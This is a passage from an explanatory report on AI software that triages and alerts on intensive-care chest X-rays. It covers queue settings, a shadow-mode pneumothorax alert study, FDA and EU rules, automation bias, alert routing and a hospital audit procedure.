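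None of these chest-film studies reported deaths, cardiac arrests or complications in intensive-care patients. The closest is a study of more than 600,000 films that paired pneumothorax-detection software with electronic alerts. According to Health Imaging's *Pairing an alert system with CAD software halves time-to-treatment for pneumothorax*, patients received oxygen sooner with the alerts than with the software alone, but the time to needle aspiration or a chest drain did not change significantly.

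### Settings to decide before switching triage on

The top priority level should contain only films with emergent findings, because any other film there makes those films wait longer to be read. The Singapore software reserves its top level for pneumothorax and free abdominal air, but has no level for misplaced tubes. Its second level held 42% of all films, because it includes enlarged hearts and nodules as well as possible pneumonia.

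*Confidence-Gated Cloud-Edge Cascade Triage via Variational Risk Minimization for Medical Imaging* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a single "urgent" label for tension pneumothorax, pneumonia, edema and a severely enlarged heart. The label covers 23% of the films in the paper's main collection, or about seven in a list of thirty. At 90% sensitivity, the model leaves about 65% of the non-urgent films unflagged. A flagged emergent film would then wait about 27 minutes, compared with 2 minutes if the flag identified emergent films perfectly.

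A cap on waiting time moves a film to the top level once it has waited too long, which protects patients whose emergent finding the software missed. But a short cap can undo the triage. If thirty films arrive at six o'clock and are read at fifteen an hour, a one-hour cap moves the remaining fifteen to the top level at seven. A film with a pneumothorax that arrives a minute later then waits an hour behind them. Films that reach the cap should therefore go ahead of everything except films flagged as emergent, and the cap should be longer than the list usually takes to clear.

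**Uncertain films.** Yang and colleagues' system has a small model that sorts the films it is confident about and passes the rest, about 20%, to a larger one. This keeps the average processing time to about a tenth of a second. That speed matters little when films wait minutes or hours to be read, so a hospital could run the larger model on every film.

Films that remain uncertain can go in a separate level just below the emergent flags. If two of the thirty films on the list are flagged as emergent and five are uncertain, an emergent film among the five waits 16 minutes on average. Films that the software cannot process, such as those that are badly cut off, belong in the same level. Otherwise they would rank with films in which the software found nothing.

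**Films labeled normal.** Moving the three normal films to the back shortens the wait for the other films by an average of 6 minutes. But if the software labels an emergent film normal, that film is read among the last four and waits 110 minutes instead of 58. When the software also flags emergent findings, the flagged films are already at the front, so the 6-minute saving mostly helps patients who can wait. The added risk falls on patients whose emergent finding is too faint for the software to detect. In intensive care, a "normal" label should leave a film where it is, and no label should move a film back if the ward ordered it because the patient suddenly got worse.

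## Alerting clinicians and auditing the system in use

An alert can reach a doctor or nurse when nobody is working through the reading list, but it interrupts them and is sometimes wrong. Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago-based group of 12 hospitals, tested an alert built on AI draft reports before showing the alert to anyone.

### The Northwestern test

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that drafts a report on any plain radiograph in about 3 seconds. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 22 radiologists wrote 11,980 reports from these drafts. The researchers compared them with 11,980 reports that the same radiologists had written earlier without drafts. The average time per film fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160, although 7 of the 22 radiologists got slower. Colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports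 without knowing which had started as drafts and found no difference in accuracy.

About a third of the films came from intensive care, so the time saving may well apply there. The accuracy review is less reassuring because it included only 200 chest films reported from drafts, and dangerous unexpected findings are so rare that those 200 may not have contained any.

A pneumothorax alert also used the drafts. From February 5 to April 24, 2024, it ran in shadow mode, logging its flags without showing them to clinicians. It screened 97,651 radiographs and flagged 78, about one a day.

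| Flagged films | Number | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78 | 100% |
| Showed a pneumothorax, according to the radiologist's final report | 56 | 72% |
| Radiologist also contacted the clinical team | 30 | 38% |
| Also met the study's criteria for a new, significant pneumothorax | 24 | 31% |

The researchers then searched all the final reports and found 33 films that met the criteria. The software had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 85%). In eight of the nine misses, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft had reported no significant pneumothorax.

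Flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the film, and radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. The difference overstates the time an alert could save, because somebody would still have to notice the flag, look at the film and call.

Two patients waited much longer. One went home from the emergency department with a large pneumothorax that the preliminary reading had missed. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist read the film. The other was in hospital for suspected pneumonia, and the ward learned of the pneumothorax 11 hours after the film, when the patient's oxygen level suddenly dropped.

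### How the software left out known and trivial cases

A simple image classifier flags every pneumothorax it detects, including one that the ward drained yesterday. The Northwestern software searched the draft's text and the patient's record for reasons to stay quiet. According to the study's supplement, it dropped a film if any of these was true:

- The draft did not report a pneumothorax.
- The request form for this film or the previous one contained a term such as "postop", "biopsy", "transplant" or "chest tube".
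- The patient had been admitted to a surgical unit or the cardiothoracic intensive-care unit in the past four days.
- The draft or a report from the past four days mentioned a chest drain, or an earlier report had already described a pneumothorax.
- A sentence about the pneumothorax contained a word such as "stable", "smaller", "tiny" or "trace".

Six of the 30 flagged films that radiologists called about did not meet the criteria. They were flagged because the patient's location or an earlier report had not reached the record when the software checked it. Flagging extra films is safer than missing films that meet the criteria. But with an up-to-date record, the software would have suppressed these six flags, even though radiologists thought them worth a call.

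The rules are poorly suited to intensive care. Patients who have just had chest surgery or a biopsy are among the most likely to develop a new air leak, and even a small leak can be an emergency for a patient on a ventilator. The word search would also drop a draft that described "a moderate pneumothorax with minimal shift of the heart" because it contains "minimal".

None of these cases lowers the 72.7%, because the researchers also excluded them when they counted the 33 films. For example, they would not have counted a new pneumothorax two days after heart surgery as either a flag or a miss.

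The study also used hospital-wide films, of which only 16% came from intensive care, 31% from outpatients and 27% from emergency departments. About one film in 3,000 met the criteria, whereas one in 175 showed unexpected air in the Amsterdam unit. An intensive-care unit could keep the rules about drains and known pneumothoraces, remove those about recent surgery and small size, then repeat the shadow test on its own films.

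### What shadow mode cannot prove

Shadow mode shows which films the software would have flagged. It can't show whether anyone would have responded, whether patients would have had a drain sooner, whether the 22 false flags would have led to unnecessary procedures, or how staff would behave after a year of alerts.

The test again used the radiologists' final reports as the reference, so it could not count findings that both the radiologists and the software missed. Such misses were more likely than usual because some radiologists had started from the same drafts that the software searched.

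### What the FDA allows triage software to do

In 2018, the US FDA created a separate category for triage and notification software, for a product called ContaCT. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the software may notify a designated list of clinicians that an image needs review. It may not point to a location on the image or remove a film from the queue, and normal reading continues alongside it. The manufacturer has to test enough cases from important subgroups and describe the situations in which the software may fail.

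These limits rule out the tube alert recommended earlier, which states the measured distance and shows the tip. Products with such alerts need clearance in another category.

| Product | FDA status | Relevant findings | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annalise Enterprise | Cleared April 2025 | Pneumothorax, tension pneumothorax, free abdominal air | Moves the film up the list |
| EFAI ETTXR | Cleared February 2025 | Breathing tube too deep or too high | Flags the film for a radiologist |
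| GE HealthCare, breathing-tube tool | Cleared October 2021 | Breathing-tube position | Marks the tip and carina and gives the distance |
| GE HealthCare, feeding-tube tool | Cleared April 2026 | Feeding-tube position | Marks the tube, airways and diaphragm |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Cleared September 2026 | Pneumothorax, among others | Marks suspicious areas |

**Tension pneumothorax and free air.** The FDA's summary of the Annalise clearance (2025) gives results at several thresholds. At a middle threshold (0.300), sensitivity was 93.6% and specificity 95.6% for tension pneumothorax, compared with 94.3% and 90.5% for free air. These percentages are consistent with totals of 125 films with tension pneumothorax and 105 with free air, enough for a fairly firm estimate. But the summary gives no separate results for intensive care or for films with a chest drain, so a hospital still has to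 check whether the software is detecting the drain instead of the pneumothorax. In the company's test-bench measurement, the software took 42 seconds per film, which doesn't include the wait before someone reads the film.

EFAI ETTXR flags a breathing tube if its tip is more than 7 cm above the carina, less than 3 cm above it, or below it. An older product, BriefCase, uses limits of 5 cm and 2 cm, so it flags a tube at 6 cm and ETTXR does not. Both use the same flag for a tube in the right main bronchus and a tube just outside the target range. According to the FDA's summary, ETTXR cannot detect a tube in the esophagus and does not account for the patient's position.

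ETTXR's sensitivity was 89.0% and its specificity 93.5%. Of the 681 films without a misplaced tube, 365 showed no breathing tube. If all roughly 44 false alarms came from the 316 films with a correctly placed tube, specificity in ventilated patients would be only 86%.

GE's tool found the tips of feeding tubes with 95.7% sensitivity and 94.1% specificity on 954 images, according to Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite with Enteric Tube Positioning AI Algorithm*, a copy of the FDA record. The user still has to decide whether the tube is in the stomach or the lung.

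A product's urgency labels can mislead. The FDA's *Indications for Use* for the triage product qXR-PTX-PE calls both pneumothorax and pleural effusion "critical", although most effusions on intensive-care films are not urgent.

Detection software, unlike triage software, can mark the locations of findings. DeepHealth's product is detection software, according to *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) lists pneumothorax, nodules and mediastinal abnormalities among the product's findings.

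Several newer products have only a "breakthrough device designation", which gives a company closer contact with FDA reviewers but no permission to sell. Aidoc received one in September 2026 for software that triages lung collapse and pneumomediastinum (Hall, 2026, *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*). Aidoc has also received the designation for software that drafts whole chest reports (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*), and Harrison.ai announced one for its own report-drafting software in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

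On April 1, 2026, the FDA refused Harrison.ai's request to exempt some radiology AI, including triage products, from review before sale, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a product stopped working well. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis may not be known before a wrong result harms the patient. It added that it had put every application in one product group on hold for reasons that included problems with performance testing, and that these applications often came from companies that already had a cleared product. A hospital can expect similar difficulty noticing when a triage alert gets worse, since one doctor looking at one film can't tell that the software has started to miss more cases.

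### European rules

The European Union has no separate category for triage software. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could do, so an alert for tension pneumothorax can fall into one of the higher classes. An independent body must assess such a product before the manufacturer can sell it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in medical devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk. Hospitals must assign trained people to oversee the system, must keep its logs for at least six months, and must stop using it and tell the supplier if it may be dangerous. The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, so a hospital should check the current date with its regulator.

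### When the software is wrong or silent

People often follow wrong advice from a computer, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

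| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated, and reading mammograms is a different task from reading bedside films, but the same risk seems to apply to chest films. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest films even after being told that the system was unreliable.

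*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured a smaller effect on X-ray readers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. At those rates, students would gain on average only if the AI were right more than about 42% of the time, and many emergent flags in intensive care are right far less often. Bedside staff with little training in reading films may respond more like the students.

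Staff may also take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, as in the feeding-tube example, although the Northwestern software missed about one in four of its target cases. The labels for Annalise Enterprise and ETTXR state that nobody should use the software to rule out a finding. Staff also get no alerts during an outage, so the ward needs a visible sign that the software is running.

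A hospital can measure how the absence of an AI alert affects radiologists by adapting the test in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest films four times, once without AI and three times with sham AI results. The sham results were wrong on 12 films, and on four of those they missed a finding. Four films give only 24 readings per session, so a hospital would need more films with missed findings. It should run the test on stored films, away from patient care.

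### Too many alerts

Radiology has less evidence on alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts when there are too many. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist quoted in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), says that triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to sort true detections from false ones. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists who were using it. Some people also reject correct AI output, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion.

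Suppose a unit takes 30 films a day and sends an alert each time Annalise flags pneumothorax or free air. At the middle setting, the software would wrongly flag about 6% of films for pneumothorax and 9.5% for free air, or between four and five false alerts a day. At the Amsterdam rate, the unit would see an unexpected air leak only about once every six days. Staff would probably stop responding to the alerts well within a year. The Northwestern software sent only about one alert a day across a whole hospital group, but partly because it left out the patients intensive-care staff worry about most.

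### Should the bedside hear before a radiologist has checked?

The case for alerting bedside staff first is strongest at night, when there may be no radiologist to check the flag. They can also do things a radiologist can't, such as scanning the chest with ultrasound, looking at the carbon dioxide trace or stopping a feed. GE's tube tools already show trained bedside staff the marked image on the X-ray machine as soon as they take the film, and the radiologist gets it straight afterwards. *Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool* describes cases in which AI helped staff detect pneumothoraces sooner in intensive-care patients with COVID-19, though a case series can't show how often alerts misled people.

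Alerting bedside staff directly risks unnecessary chest drains, because 28% of the Northwestern flags were on films with no pneumothorax, and bedside staff are less able than a radiologist to recognize a skin fold that looks like one. A triage alert that gives no location also doesn't tell the doctor which side to examine. A radiologist on duty can check a flagged film in a minute or two and remove many of the false alarms.

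A reasonable rule is to alert bedside clinicians directly only when they can check the finding within minutes and the first step in response does little harm if the alert is wrong. All other alerts should go to the radiologist.

| Finding flagged by software | First recipient | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pneumothorax on a ventilator (emergent) | Bedside doctor and radiologist together | Examine the patient and scan both sides with ultrasound |
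| Breathing tube possibly in a bronchus or too high (emergent) | Bedside doctor and radiologist together | Check the carbon dioxide trace, the depth mark and the head position |
| Feeding tube possibly in the airway (emergent) | Patient's nurse and radiologist together | Stop or hold the feed |
| Possible free abdominal air (emergent) | Radiologist; the senior doctor on the unit if no radiologist is reading | Check for recent surgery, then call a surgeon or order a CT scan |
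| Any urgent finding | Radiologist, through the reading list | Confirm, then message the patient's doctor |
| Any actionable non-urgent finding | No alert | Radiologist puts the follow-up in the report |
| Not actionable | No alert | None |

An emergent alert that nobody acknowledges within five minutes should go to the nurse in charge, which leaves ten minutes of the suggested limit. The message should state the check to make, for example "Possible pneumothorax, scan both sides now". Before using this table, a hospital has to check each product's label, because the intended users differ. ETTXR sends its notifications to radiologists, and Annalise Enterprise is for clinicians qualified to interpret chest films, so a hospital shouldn't simply forward their flags to nurses.

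### An audit procedure

The hospital has to do some of this work because review before sale can't cover local films, staff and machines. The American College of Radiology (ACR), commenting on the exemption petition, called for quality programs at each site before, during and after a system goes live. The following procedure would fit an intensive-care unit.

1. **Log every film.** Record the time of exposure, the software's version and output, who received an alert, when they acknowledged it, and when somebody treated the patient. Compare the number of films taken with the number processed each day, so that an outage shows up quickly.

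2. **Find every missed emergent finding.** Final reports are not enough, because radiologists miss some findings too. Each time a doctor places an unplanned chest drain, repositions a breathing tube or operates for a perforated bowel, look back at the patient's films from the previous 24 hours. Also check CT scans, cardiac arrests and incident reports.

3. **Record every misclassified finding.** Have a radiologist and an intensive-care doctor agree on the correct urgency class, and enter it in a table against the class the software gave. Count emergent findings that the software put in a lower class as misses. Note separately whether the software failed to see the finding or a filter suppressed the alert.

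4. **Sample the unflagged films.** Ask a radiologist who has not seen the software's output to read a random sample every month. In the earlier example of 1,000 films, 884 had no flag and two of those showed an emergent finding. A random sample of 300 has only a 56% chance of including either one, so add a second sample of films that scored just below the threshold. Use only the random sample to estimate the miss rate.

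5. **Measure time from film to treatment.** For emergent findings, stop the clock when a doctor drains the chest or moves the tube, or when a nurse stops the feed. Report the median and the share that took longer than the limit. If a hospital switches alerts on for randomly chosen weeks at first, it can compare those weeks with the others, which is more reliable than comparing this year with last.

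6. **Review false alerts.** Count those that led to a procedure, a repeat film or a lost feed. If there are too many alerts but few misses, raise the threshold or narrow the routing before abandoning the system.

7. **Decide in advance when to switch off.** The limit below is a suggestion for a product that the hospital expects to find 90% of emergent findings. After each block of 20 emergent films, switch the alerts off if the software missed five or more.

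| True sensitivity | Chance of five or more misses in 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 60% | 95% |

The rule rarely stops a product that works as expected, but it often needs more than one block to detect a modest decline. A unit that takes 30 films a day would need about a month to collect 20 emergent films if one film in 50 shows an emergent finding, and more than four months if one in 200 does. Smaller units could pool their results with other hospitals that use the same version of the product.

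Some events should stop the alerts immediately, even if the current block is not full. These include serious harm to a patient because staff trusted an alert or its absence, an update that the hospital has not tested, and a failure in the record feed that a filter depends on. The software should then return to shadow mode, so that the log continues and the hospital can see whether a repair worked. The hospital has to tell the ward the same day, because staff who expect a call may otherwise assume that no call means no urgent finding.
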